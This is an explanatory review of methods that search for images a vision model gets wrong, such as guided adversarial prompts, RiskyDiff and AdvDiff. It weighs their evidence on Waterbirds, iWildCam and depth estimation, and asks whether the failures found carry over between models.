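Text guidance with the word "fog" produced fog that was denser further from the camera or gathered near the floor, as real fog can. Image guidance, with photographs from Common Corruptions as the target, produced fog that was more even across the picture, like the fog in that suite. Image guidance still tended to give the lower error. That makes sense when the test fog is artificial, but the more realistic pictures might be better training data for a robot in real smoke.

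The diffusion model failed to produce noisy pictures from either kind of target. Yeo and colleagues say that guided adversarial prompts for depth did not work consistently across all corruptions, which they attribute to ambiguity. The word "noise" has several meanings, and noisy photographs of rooms share more than the noise. A clean picture of a living room may already be close to the average of 100 noisy living rooms, so the search may gain little by adding grain. Subtracting the average encoding of clean rooms from that of noisy rooms and steering along the difference might help, but the preprint does not report testing this.

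### Adaptation to a known corruption

The 100 photographs used for image guidance came from the corruption test suites. The team tested the U-Net on fog from both Common Corruptions and 3D Common Corruptions, and each time the target photographs had fog from the same suite as the test. Text guidance used the corruption's name. Both kinds of guidance gave the search information about the corruption being tested, so neither fog nor blur was unseen.

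The leak of individual test photographs is probably harmless, because the search receives no depth maps for them, only one averaged vector that can hold very little information about any particular room. The vector does convey the type of damage.

An engineer who knows that the photographs will be out of focus can also use a simpler method, which is to blur the original training photographs with a program. This takes very little computation, works at any severity, and keeps every depth map correct. The preprint doesn't compare guided prompts with this method. Guidance is more attractive for conditions that are easy to photograph or describe but hard to program, such as the look of a particular forest at night.

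### Waterbirds, where the right pairs are missing

The Waterbirds training set has 1,139 photographs, of which 874 show landbirds on land and 265 show waterbirds on water. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A classifier that uses only the background would correctly label every training image but exactly half of the test images.

The guidance needs no information about the test conditions here. ALIA's seven descriptions include "standing in the snow in a forest" and "swimming in a lake with mountains in the background", and the training photographs already contain both land and water. Yeo and colleagues say on their project page that the target domain is the same as the training domain. The training photographs lack only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

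All eight guided adversarial prompts, four for each type of bird, have the same target, the average of the seven descriptions. Because both types of bird share this target, the choice to put landbirds on water must come from the classifier's errors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the search is considering three backgrounds for pictures of landbirds. The adversarial term is minus the logarithm of the probability of "waterbird", and the search lowers the sum.

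| Background for a landbird | Probability of "waterbird" | Adversarial term | Guidance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Lake | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Neon pattern | 0.98 | 0.02 | 10.00 | 10.02 |

For landbirds, the neon pattern scores highest without guidance because the classifier gets it wrong most often. Without the adversarial term, the forest and the lake tie. When the two terms are added together, the lake scores highest. For waterbirds, the forest and the lake swap scores, so the forest has the highest total. The results with real prompts were much the same, and most of the images showed one of the two missing combinations.

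Yeo and colleagues then varied the number of pictures added to the classifier's training data from about 52 to 839. Unguided adversarial prompts fell behind the fixed prompt "nature" as the number grew, while ALIA's descriptions beat "nature" throughout. Guided adversarial prompts did best when few pictures were added.

A rough count helps explain why the lead appeared with few pictures. Three of ALIA's seven descriptions mention water or a beach. If the generator follows all seven equally often, for both types of bird in their training proportions, about 46% of the pictures show a missing combination. If nearly all of a method's pictures show a missing combination, it needs only about half as many pictures to supply the same number of counterexamples. This advantage should shrink once the training set has plenty of counterexamples.

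Adding the missing pairs can also remove most of the false clue that the background gives. A real set of 839 photographs with the missing combinations has 650 landbirds on water and 189 waterbirds on land. If it were added to the training set, landbirds would make up 82% of the birds on land, 71% of those on water and 77% overall, so the background would hardly help the classifier guess the type of bird.

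### Which kind of guidance worked best

The team compared several forms of guidance on Waterbirds. One replaces CLIP with the noise-prediction loss from Textual Inversion, computed on 50 unlabelled photographs that show both types of bird on both backgrounds. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Measure of closeness | Text, with CLIP | Images, with CLIP | Images, with Textual Inversion |
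|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 84.0 | 77.3 | 83.6 |
| Cosine | 82.5 | 72.7 | not tested |

The accuracies are given without a spread, so the difference between 84.0 and 83.6 can't be distinguished from noise. The gap of nearly 7 points between text guidance and CLIP image guidance is harder to dismiss. It is possibly because the photographs contain birds, so their average pulls the prompt towards birds as well as backgrounds, whereas the text descriptions leave out the class name.

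Yeo and colleagues say they chose the cosine for image guidance because it performed best, citing this comparison, but in the table the squared distance beats the cosine by 4.6 points. They may have judged performance on another dataset.

Textual Inversion also gives cleaner evidence that the classifier's feedback helps. Prompts guided only by Textual Inversion gave worse results than ALIA's descriptions, but adding the adversarial loss made the results at least as good as those of the CLIP-guided adversarial prompts. These two searches differ mainly in whether they use the classifier's errors, whereas ALIA's descriptions and guided adversarial prompts differ in several ways at once. On iWildCam, however, Textual Inversion did not produce pictures faithful to the target photographs.

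### iWildCam and two new cameras

The iWildCam experiment has about 6,000 training photographs, and some of its seven classes have as few as 50. The test photographs come from two camera locations that don't appear in the training or validation sets.

The team divided the test photographs into four groups by location and time of day, counting 9:00 to 17:00 as day and 20:00 to 5:00 as night. They drew 64 photographs at random from each group, without their labels, and optimised one prompt for each group. They then used each prompt to repaint the surroundings in training photographs taken at the matching time of day.

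This is adaptation to known cameras, as the blur experiment was adaptation to a known corruption. It is a more realistic use of the method because a biologist who puts up a new camera soon has hundreds of unlabelled photographs from it, and nobody could write a short program that imitates how that site looks in photographs.

A ResNet50 trained with pictures from guided adversarial prompts averaged 83.97% accuracy over three training runs, against 72.94% with pictures from a fixed template. The team also tried adding either 2,224 pictures, as in the original ALIA experiment, or 556, a quarter of that. Using the smaller number lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points for adversarial prompts, guided or not, and by 9 points for ALIA's descriptions.

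Guided adversarial prompts did best at both dataset sizes, but with 556 pictures the unguided prompts came close and beat ALIA's descriptions. The unguided prompts' pictures didn't resemble the test locations, and some showed snow even though the test camera faces grass. Similarly unrealistic backgrounds helped little on Waterbirds.

The two datasets probably need different training images. A Waterbirds classifier has learned one false rule, and pictures of birds on water or land are the most direct way to break it. An iWildCam classifier has to handle places it has never seen, and any unfamiliar background may teach it to rely more on the animal. Separate prompts for each class may also create a shortcut on Waterbirds. This shortcut is absent on iWildCam because all classes share the same four prompts.

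The guided search needs fewer added pictures, but it doesn't save computation. On iWildCam it takes five times as many steps as the unguided search, so it generates 320,000 pictures in all, about 144 for every picture in the larger added set and 576 for every one in the smaller set. Generated pictures have no labelling cost, so someone with a fixed amount of computation could instead generate many more pictures with ALIA, at least until adding more stops helping.

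### How even the comparison with ALIA is

ALIA ran without its confidence filter, which probably lowered its score by a point or two. The difference in training regimes was larger. Yeo and colleagues tried two regimes on iWildCam and reported each method's result under the one that worked better for it. For ALIA, they took a classifier not yet trained on iWildCam and trained it on the real and generated pictures together for 100 epochs (passes through the data). For their own method, they took a classifier already trained on iWildCam, froze every layer except the last, and trained it for 20 epochs.

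Letting each method use its best training regime is a reasonable way to find out which complete procedure gives higher accuracy, but a poor way to compare the pictures. The last layer of a ResNet50 with seven classes has about 14,000 of the network's more than 23 million weights. A classifier that keeps almost all its weights fixed can change less when three quarters of the added pictures are removed, so freezing may explain some of the difference between a loss of 1 to 3 points and a loss of 9. The starting classifier's filename also suggests that it had been trained with RandAugment.

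The two methods also differed in which photographs they edited. The team applied the guided adversarial prompts only to photographs from the right time of day, but applied each of ALIA's descriptions to photographs from the whole training set. "In a forest in the dark" could therefore be applied to a photograph taken at noon, and at ALIA's SDEdit strength of 0.5 some of the daylight may remain. The team tried three strengths and two guidance scales for ALIA, and the values its developers had published gave the highest validation accuracy.

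On Waterbirds, the difference in SDEdit strength may matter more. At ALIA's listed strength of 0.3, the original photograph has a weight of about 0.77 in the starting latent, so turning a forest into a lake would be difficult. If the comparison used that strength, ALIA's descriptions were unlikely to produce the missing pairs, however well worded. Running all the prompts at the same strength, and training on both sets of iWildCam pictures under both regimes, would show how much of the lead comes from the prompts.

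## Are the failures found specific to one model?

The search for an adversarial prompt uses the errors of a single task model, and Yeo and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as tailored to that model. If they are right, every new model needs its own search, whereas one search could supply training pictures for many models if they share most of their failures. The 2024 preprint includes two experiments that swap pictures between two models, and the results support different answers.

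### Network, architecture or data

A model's failure may have one of three sources. It may be specific to one trained network, because training starts from random weights and a second run would end up with different weaknesses. It may come from the architecture. A convolutional network such as ResNet50 processes an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can compare distant parts directly, so different backgrounds may cause them to fail. Or it may come from the training data. If every giraffe in the training set stands in daylight, any model trained on it may miss giraffes at night.

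Each possibility predicts a different result when other models receive the same pictures.

| Source of the high loss | Same architecture, trained again | Other architecture, same data | Other architecture, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | low loss | low loss | low loss |
| Architecture | high loss | low loss | low loss |
| Training data | high loss | high loss | low loss |
| Label mismatch | high loss | high loss | high loss |

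The table includes label mismatch because it is easy to confuse with a weakness that many models share. If the generator has moved a wall, every good depth estimator's prediction will differ from the label.

Real failures usually have mixed causes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 with many other classifiers and counted the test photographs that only one of the two got right. The count was higher when the other classifier had a different architecture than when it was the same network trained again, and higher still when it was trained on a different dataset. Most of the classifiers had similar overall accuracy, so the differences weren't simply due to one being better. Changing the dataset also changed which subjects a model was good at. A version of CLIP did better on man-made things and the ResNet-50 did better on nature,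 but changing only the architecture produced no such pattern.

Models with very different architectures can make the same errors when they share data. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify land cover from an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths per pixel. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in all five training runs. If each model had independently misclassified 30% of the pixels, all ten would have missed the same pixel only about once in 170,000. Most of the shared errors confused one particular class with another, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that the measured spectra are ambiguous. Adding difficult examples to the training data would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to separate the classes. Generated images are more promising when a model fails because it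 has seen too few examples of something, such as giraffes at night.

### Two classifiers swap training pictures

For iWildCam, Yeo and colleagues ran the guided adversarial search against the ResNet50, then against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. They then trained each classifier on each set of pictures. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

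| Extra training pictures | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic prompt | 72.94 | 73.07 |
| Prompts found with the ResNet50 | 83.97 | 72.61 |
| Prompts found with the ViT | 83.87 | 77.21 |

The ResNet50 gained about 11 points whether it was trained with its own pictures or the ViT's, and the 0.10-point difference between the two is too small to be meaningful. The ViT gained 4.1 points with its own pictures and lost 0.5 with the ResNet50's. So only the ViT's results are evidence that the pictures are specific to a model.

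Pictures found with a different model significantly improved the ResNet50 compared with agnostic prompts, but they did not help the ViT at all. The preprint's conclusion that pictures found with one model can still significantly improve another is therefore too general for these results.

Pictures transfer in only one direction, perhaps because the ViT's failures include most of the ResNet50's, along with others of its own. One might expect this if the ViT were the stronger model, but with agnostic pictures the two had almost the same accuracy. The swap experiment measures only accuracy after training. Running each classifier on the other's pictures before training would show which ones it already gets right.

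Both searches also steered their pictures towards the same test locations, so some of the ResNet50's gain from the ViT's pictures may come from their resemblance to those locations. But the ResNet50's pictures were steered the same way and didn't help the ViT, so resemblance alone was apparently not enough to help that model.

The two classifiers may also need different repairs. For their own pictures, Yeo and colleagues preferred to train only the last layer, which can change how a classifier weighs its existing features but cannot create new ones. Some pictures may therefore expose a weakness that this training can't remove. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) shows that the repair that works can depend on the architecture. It adapts models that find shadows in overhead images to a new city by retraining either the encoder, which extracts features, or the decoder, which turns them into a prediction.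 Retraining the decoder helped one model but made another worse, while retraining the encoder had the opposite effect.

The iWildCam swap also used only one ResNet50 and one ViT, so it cannot show whether its result comes from architecture or from chance differences in training. A second ViT, trained from a different random start, would help. If the first ViT's pictures improved the second ViT and the ResNet50's did not, architecture would be the more likely explanation.

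### Two depth estimators see each other's pictures

The depth experiment tests whether pictures found with one model also cause errors in another, without any training on them. The losses below use the same scales as the earlier depth results, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

| Pictures | U-Net's loss | DPT's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.55 | 1.76 |
| From the model's own adversarial prompts | 7.63 | 6.46 |
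| From the other model's adversarial prompts | 7.17 | 5.39 |

Prompts found for the U-Net raise its loss by 5.08, and prompts found for DPT raise it by 4.62, which is 91% as much. DPT's loss rises by 4.70 with its own prompts and by 3.63 with the U-Net's, which is 77% as much. These results support Yeo and colleagues' conclusion that prompts found for one model also produce a high loss in another, even though the two models differ in architecture, training data and loss function.

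It is less clear how much of the transfer comes from the search. Generated pictures look different from photographs, so even the prompt "room" might raise both losses considerably. The preprint does not give the two models' losses on pictures from agnostic prompts or unoptimised random vectors. With such a baseline, the share of the search's effect that transfers would be

(loss on borrowed pictures − baseline) / (loss on own pictures − baseline).

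This share would be 83% if unoptimised pictures gave the U-Net a loss of 5, but only 27% if they gave it a loss of 7. For DPT, the share would be 69% with a baseline of 3 and 27% with a baseline of 5. The original images are therefore a poor baseline for deciding whether the models share the specific weaknesses that the search found.

*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) includes a better control, random search. Its method, PROBE, searches for small changes to the input that make a model fail. Changes that PROBE found with one model made a second model fail 29.8% of the time, against 16.0% for changes from random search. In the opposite direction, the rates were 16.6% and 6.9%. PROBE's advantage therefore carried over to the other model, although some models failed more easily than others. For example, the changes that random search found with the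 first model made that model fail only 11.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the second.

Early stopping probably also makes the U-Net's 91% look higher. The search against the U-Net stops when the loss reaches 8.0 on the table's scale, so the average loss on its own prompts cannot rise much above 7.63. Without this limit, the loss on its own pictures might have risen further above the loss on DPT's. Removing the limit would not fully fix this, because a longer search would also have produced more label mismatch.

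The depth maps may also have affected the results. DPT's prompts came from searches on five datasets, while the U-Net trained only on Taskonomy. If the swap used depth maps from all five, the U-Net's errors may have come from unfamiliar scenes as well as from the adversarial styles. Using the same depth maps for every prompt would remove this doubt.

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that RiskyDiff's pictures for a ResNet-50 also fool other architectures, so transfer between models is not limited to prompt searches. But Yeo and colleagues did not measure, in either of their swaps, both whether the pictures fool the other model and whether training on them improves it. Fine-tuning the U-Net on DPT's pictures and DPT on the U-Net's would be useful, because pictures that fool both models might still help only one of them.

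Yeo and colleagues also compared pictures made for the two versions of DPT, one of which had already been trained on corruptions and with an extra consistency requirement on its predictions. They saw no obvious differences in style. This is weak evidence against failures being specific to one trained network, because differences too small for a person to see can still affect a model. According to the project page, the differences between pictures made for different models may look subtle or unintuitive but still make the training data more useful. The iWildCam results fit that claim for the ViT but not for the ResNet50.

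### Eight rounds against one

Fine-tuning changes the U-Net's weights, so the second round of a repeated search looks for failures in a slightly different network. The eight-round experiment can therefore also test how much a prompt's usefulness depends on the current weights.

The eight rounds, each searching for four new prompts, ended with about the same error on Common Corruptions as the single round with the same total number of prompts. If the most useful failures changed greatly after each round, the eight rounds should have done better, because the search could keep adapting. The project page for the journal version concludes that a single round is sufficient.

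This suggests that many of the useful failures were already present in the original network, so finding them did not require several rounds. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a loss of variety could have cancelled out a benefit from adapting the prompts. Yeo and colleagues seem to say, in a slightly ambiguous sentence, that the single round produced much more diverse styles.

To keep finding new failures, Yeo and colleagues had to lengthen the prompts between rounds. For example, they went from one placeholder token in the first round to eight in the second, which raised the number of values the search can adjust from 768 to 6,144.

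The U-Net had become harder to fool with the kinds of pictures it had trained on, which can be read as good news, but a search with more freedom could still fool it easily enough. Difficulty in finding another short prompt is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has no weaknesses left.

### Prompts of different lengths

Yeo and colleagues tested whether training on prompts of one length protects against prompts of other lengths. They used sets of four prompts, with 1, 8, 16 or 32 tokens per prompt, and tested on new prompts of the same length and of neighbouring lengths. For example, they trained with 8 tokens and tested with 16, and vice versa.

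The loss was generally higher when the length changed, except when going from one token to eight.

The loss is higher both when going from 8 tokens to 16 and when going from 16 to 8, and the same applies to 16 and 32. If longer prompts produced harder pictures, that would explain the higher loss in only one direction. For these pairs, the U-Net seems to have learned something about the pictures that is specific to the prompt length. Between 1 and 8 tokens, a difference in difficulty could explain the results, because the one-token pictures may be harder.

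The test didn't include distant pairs such as 1 and 32, and each set had only four prompts, so one very strange prompt could change a set's average. Still, the results agree with the repeated rounds, where changing the length made it easier to find new failures.

### Repairing a failure or learning a style

If the U-Net misjudges walls with busy patterns, training on adversarial pictures might teach it to ignore patterns when estimating distance, which would also help in real rooms. Or it might learn to read the particular patterns that Stable Diffusion draws in response to eight-token adversarial prompts. Either would lower the loss on new pictures from similar prompts.

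The improvement on Common Corruptions is the best evidence that the training repaired something more general, because those test images don't come from prompts. Using random vectors did not produce this improvement, so learning to handle generated images in general cannot explain it alone. But the difference between prompt lengths suggests that part of what the U-Net learned was narrower.

A more direct test would repeat the search on the fine-tuned U-Net with the same prompt lengths and stopping threshold, but many new random starts. If the search still reached the threshold easily, fine-tuning would have fixed only a narrow set of failures. A second test could use another generator to make images from the same depth maps, with similar lighting, patterns and materials. If the U-Net did well only on Stable Diffusion's images, it would have learned that generator's style. Real photographs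 of rooms with those features would be better still, but researchers would first have to identify which features caused the errors.

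## What other ways are there to generate images that a model gets wrong?

Several methods leave the prompt embedding unchanged and instead adjust each image during denoising so that a classifier is more likely to get it wrong. Others start with photographs that the classifier already gets wrong, describe the pattern in words and use that description as the prompt. Only some of these methods were then tested by training the classifier on the generated images to see whether it improved.

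### Pushing the picture during denoising

At each denoising step, the generator has a noisy latent and an estimate of the noise in it. Subtracting all of this noise at once gives a rough preview of the finished picture. RiskyDiff, the method in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, shows this preview to the classifier, computes a score S that is high when the classifier is wrong, and uses backpropagation to find how the latent would have to change to raise it. It then alters the noise estimate ε before taking the step:

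new ε = ε − s·√(1 − ᾱ)·∇S/‖∇S‖.

Here ∇S is the slope of the score with respect to the latent, and ᾱ grows from nearly 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. Dividing the slope by its length leaves only its direction, so the setting s controls how strongly the method steers generation.

Backpropagation covers one denoising step at a time, which takes much less memory than the prompt search, which backpropagates through all five steps. But each image needs its own set of adjustments.

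The preview matters because ordinary classifiers are not trained on half-denoised pictures. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, give the classifier the noisy picture itself, and they found that its pushes had little effect in the early steps. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, use a preview like RiskyDiff's. In one of their examples, a small fish disappears from beside a tiger shark, and the classifier labels the picture as another kind of shark. Some pixels change by 188 brightness levels out of 255, which is more than an ordinary pixel attack could have changed them.

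### How RiskyDiff tries to keep the label right

RiskyDiff generates images with Stable-unCLIP, which takes a class name and the CLIP embedding of an image as conditions. For each class, RiskyDiff computes the mean and spread of the CLIP embeddings of the classifier's validation photographs, then samples new embeddings from a normal distribution with those values. A small neural network, the error predictor, is trained on the same photographs to recognise which embeddings tend to go with the classifier's mistakes. RiskyDiff keeps sampling until the error predictor predicts a mistake, and only then generates the image.

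The score that guides the denoising has two parts:

S = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·(h(x)·t).

The first is the classifier's loss on the preview x. The second, the *conformity score*, is the product of CLIP's embedding of the preview, h(x), and its embedding of the class name, t, and is larger when the picture fits the name. A picture of a cat should therefore still score highly against the name "cat" while the classifier misclassifies it.

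The two parts compete. The paper's appendix gives the share of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in different surroundings, as the push gets stronger:

| Strength s | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified (%) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 21.4 | 40.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 73.8 |

When s was above 20, the developers saw many more pictures that no longer showed the right class, including a strange-looking aeroplane, so they chose 10 for most datasets. With s at 10, raising λ from 0 to 0.0001 lowered the share of misclassified pictures only from 41.3% to 40.2%, and the pictures seemed to fit their classes better when the developers inspected them. At λ = 0.1, the share fell to 15.9%.

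*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* gives examples and the developers' own inspection, but no count and no study with independent judges, so it is unknown how often the final pictures show the right class. A high conformity score is weak evidence, because the method optimises the pictures for that score and CLIP can be fooled too. Kollovieh and colleagues did run a human study for their method, which they cite as evidence that their pictures keep their meaning.

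On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 misclassified 71.5% of the pictures that RiskyDiff generated to target it, and three other classifiers misclassified 39% to 43% of the same pictures. On NICO++, however, a ViT misclassified only 6.4% of the pictures generated to target the ResNet-50, so those failures seem mostly specific to the ResNet-50.

On PACS, a dataset with seven classes in four styles, pictures made for the ResNet-50 fooled an EfficientNet-B2 in 46.8% of cases, while pictures made for the EfficientNet itself fooled it in only 19.8%. DenseNet-121 showed the same pattern, with 34.8% against 19.3%. Label mismatch could explain this, since the developers set s to 20 for PACS, the highest value at which they had not noticed many bad pictures on NICO++. But the pictures may simply be hard for every model, and training on them did help.

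### What training on RiskyDiff's pictures achieved

The developers trained the PACS classifiers on paintings and tested them on photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained the NICO++ classifiers on objects in four kinds of surroundings and tested them on two other kinds. They added 840 generated pictures to the PACS training data and 7,200 to the NICO++ training data, and repeated each training run three times. The figures are percentage accuracies on the unfamiliar styles or surroundings.

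| Added to the training data | PACS, ResNet-50 | PACS, ViT | NICO++, ResNet-50 | NICO++, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.7 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Mixup | 72.4 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| Plain Stable-unCLIP pictures | 74.4 | 73.6 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| AdvDiffuser pictures | 74.2 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| AdvDiff pictures | 74.4 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| RiskyDiff pictures | 81.4 | 79.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 |

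RiskyDiff came first in every column and with the two other architectures tested. Across all four classifiers, it raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.8 points on PACS and by 1.1 to 3.7 points on NICO++. However, it beat Mixup, which needs no generator, by only about one point on NICO++.

RiskyDiff's pictures helped least on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set, which resembles the training data and where they beat plain Stable-unCLIP pictures by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

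It is hard to tell which part of RiskyDiff produced these gains. The developers tested the error predictor and the guidance separately, but they measured only how often the pictures fooled the classifier, not its accuracy after training on them. RiskyDiff also draws on the validation photographs, which the classifier doesn't train on, so some of the benefit may come from pictures that match the dataset better, whether or not they are difficult. A useful control would train a classifier on pictures generated from the same random embeddings without the error predictor or the classifier's gradient.

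According to the paper, pictures from the older methods sometimes lowered accuracy because their labels were wrong. That explanation doesn't fit one of the paper's clearest cases. Adding AdvDiff's pictures lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy on NICO++ pictures with familiar surroundings from 82.5% to 77.9%, but the DenseNet's predictions had matched the labels of 81% of the AdvDiff pictures. Most of those labels were therefore probably right, and something else about the pictures, such as their artificial look, may have caused much of the drop.

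None of these tests used blur, noise or the other corruptions in Common Corruptions. They support the idea that difficult generated images can help a model handle new styles and surroundings, which is related to, but different from, robustness to unseen corruptions.

### AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) combines denoising with an ordinary pixel attack. After each denoising step, it changes the picture slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and the next step removes whatever looks like noise. Changes that survive many rounds tend to look natural. Each change must stay smaller than the noise at that step, so the attack gets weaker towards the end.

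When AdvDiffuser starts from a real photograph, it protects the main object with a mask, much as inpainting does. The mask comes from Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of a picture that a classifier relied on for its prediction, so this works if the classifier relied on the object. If a Waterbirds classifier relied on the background instead, the mask would presumably cover the water and leave the bird open to change. Yeo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their masks from separate models.

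Chen and colleagues also used their method for training, on CIFAR-10. They tested three versions against attacks that had played no part in the training:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Under a recolouring attack | Under a "perceptual" attack | Under a warping attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | 81.8 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 1.5 |
| New pictures | 61.2 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 6.8 |
| Both | 67.0 | 35.0 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
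| Pixel-level adversarial training | 90.2 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The perceptual attack limits changes using a measure of how similar two pictures look, whereas a pixel attack limits the change to each pixel. AdvDiffuser has a clear advantage over pixel-level training against the perceptual attack. The two are about equal against recolouring, and every version fails almost completely against warping, although Chen and colleagues describe all of theirs as gaining some robustness to all the attacks. The same architecture reaches 94.7% on clean pictures with normal training, so their method lowers clean accuracy by 13 to 34 points. That would be a very large loss to accept for robustness to fog or blur, which are not chosen to fool the model.

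AdvDiff pushes each image towards one chosen wrong answer from the classifier. The generator still receives the correct class at every step, which is the main way the method keeps the label correct. AdvDiff also repeats the whole generation several times (five for ImageNet) and adjusts the starting noise after each run according to the classifier's final answer. Dai and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on the generated images in their main experiments.

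Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff fools a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 99.8% of the time, but in the RiskyDiff paper's rerun the figure is 12.5%. AdvDiffuser's success rate also falls, from 95.4% in Dai and colleagues' comparison to 65.1% in the rerun. Neither paper explains a gap this large. One possibility is that AdvDiff's pictures rely on very fine detail. The RiskyDiff team saved every picture before testing it, and some of that detail may have been lost because saving an image usually rounds its pixel values. This would fit with Dai and colleagues' own finding that AdvDiff's success rate fell from 99.8% to 41.6% when another diffusion model first cleaned the pictures.

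If that is right, many of AdvDiff's pictures are more like pixel attacks than difficult scenes, and training on them should do little to improve a model's performance on real photographs. Optimising a prompt embedding leaves less room for exploiting pixel-level details, because the same embedding is used to generate many pictures.

Running times are just as hard to compare. Dai and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per picture for AdvDiff and 38.6 for AdvDiffuser, while the RiskyDiff team measured 8.6 and 7.4. Both teams wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) find the same problem across the wider field. Papers use different datasets, generators, classifiers and training procedures, so they rebuilt a range of methods in one codebase. Methods that search for a model's failures need a similar comparison.

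More recent work has tried to make such pictures look more natural. In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) argue that each earlier diffusion method suits only one kind of attack, and they propose a more flexible framework.

### From a list of errors to a caption

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) start with the mistakes a model makes when classifying real photographs. For each class, they compute CLIP embeddings of the validation photographs and fit a linear classifier to separate those the model got right from those it got wrong. The direction at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary points from easy photographs to hard ones.

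They tested this method on faces labelled "old" or "young", in a training set where most of the old faces were men and most of the young ones were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors, even though it was given no information that gender mattered.

To turn a direction into words, Jain and colleagues take a plain caption r, such as "a photo of a cat", and many more detailed captions c. They score each one by how well

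(c − r)/‖c − r‖

lines up with the direction, where c and r stand for the captions' CLIP embeddings. Subtracting r removes what the captions have in common and leaves what the extra words add. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the hard cats turned out to be white cats on grass.

Another test checked the captions against known answers. It removed most of the training images of one member of each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The caption for the underrepresented animal or object scored highest in 80% of the classes and was among the top two in 95%.

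They used Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures per class from the hard captions, then retrained the last layer of the classifier on them. On real test photographs that resembled the hard captions, this improved accuracy more than retraining on pictures from the plain captions did. Pictures from the easy captions brought no such advantage on easy photographs. The paper shows these gains only as curves. They deliberately used a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, because a model trained on the full dataset was 93% accurate and made too few errors to study.

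The label is fairly reliable with this method because the caption names the class and no gradient pushes the generator away from it. The main risk, as with any generated image, is that the generator draws something badly. The method also doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, only a record of which answers were wrong.

However, this method has three limits that an adversarial prompt does not. It can only find failures that already occur among the validation photographs, so if none of them shows fog, it cannot find a direction towards fog. It finds only one direction per class, so it may miss a second weakness. Someone also has to supply the candidate captions.

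Jain and colleagues also turned directions straight into pictures, without first turning them into captions. They rotated the embedding of the plain caption towards the hard direction and gave it to a generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. The further they rotated it, the more often the classifier failed. They didn't train on these pictures because the suitable generators in 2022 were either closed or had been trained on less data. RiskyDiff does something similar with a newer generator. It uses a more flexible version of their linear classifier to predict errors, and it also adds the push during denoising.

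### Searching with readable prompts

One can search for failures that don't yet appear in any photograph by trying combinations of attributes in text prompts. In 2023, Metzen and colleagues did this with PromptAttack, a method for finding rare kinds of object that an image classifier handles badly. It fills a template with attributes, generates pictures for each prompt and measures the classifier's accuracy on them.

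Five attributes, such as colour, viewpoint, weather, background and size, with four values each give 1,024 possible prompts. PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing to choose a smaller set in which every combination of a few values still appears. In this example, 16 well-chosen prompts are enough to include every pair of values, such as "red" with "snow", but they could miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

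LANCE, also from 2023, starts from real test photographs. It captions a photograph, has a language model change one part of the caption, such as the background, and edits the picture to match. If the classifier's prediction changes, the edited part of the caption indicates a possible cause.

Both methods are mainly diagnostic. Their developers used them to measure weaknesses, not to show that training on the images removes those weaknesses. An engineer could still use the prompts to make training data.

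### Looking for uncertainty instead of errors

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues proposed feedback-guided data synthesis in 2023 for datasets in which some classes have very few photographs. Like RiskyDiff, it pushes the picture during denoising, but in its most successful form it raises the classifier's uncertainty instead of its loss. The usual measure is the entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

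where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when all the probabilities are equal.

Yeo and colleagues' objective for iWildCam has the same optimum as entropy but rewards pictures short of that optimum differently. Suppose that, with their seven classes, the classifier gives a picture a 0.94 probability of being "giraffe". Adding an elephant so that each animal gets 0.475 raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.94, which covers 37% of the distance to the maximum of 1.95. Under the iWildCam objective, the same change covers only 23% of the distance. Entropy therefore gives a search a stronger incentive to mix two classes in one picture, which makes the labels depend more on how closely the generator keeps to the requested class.

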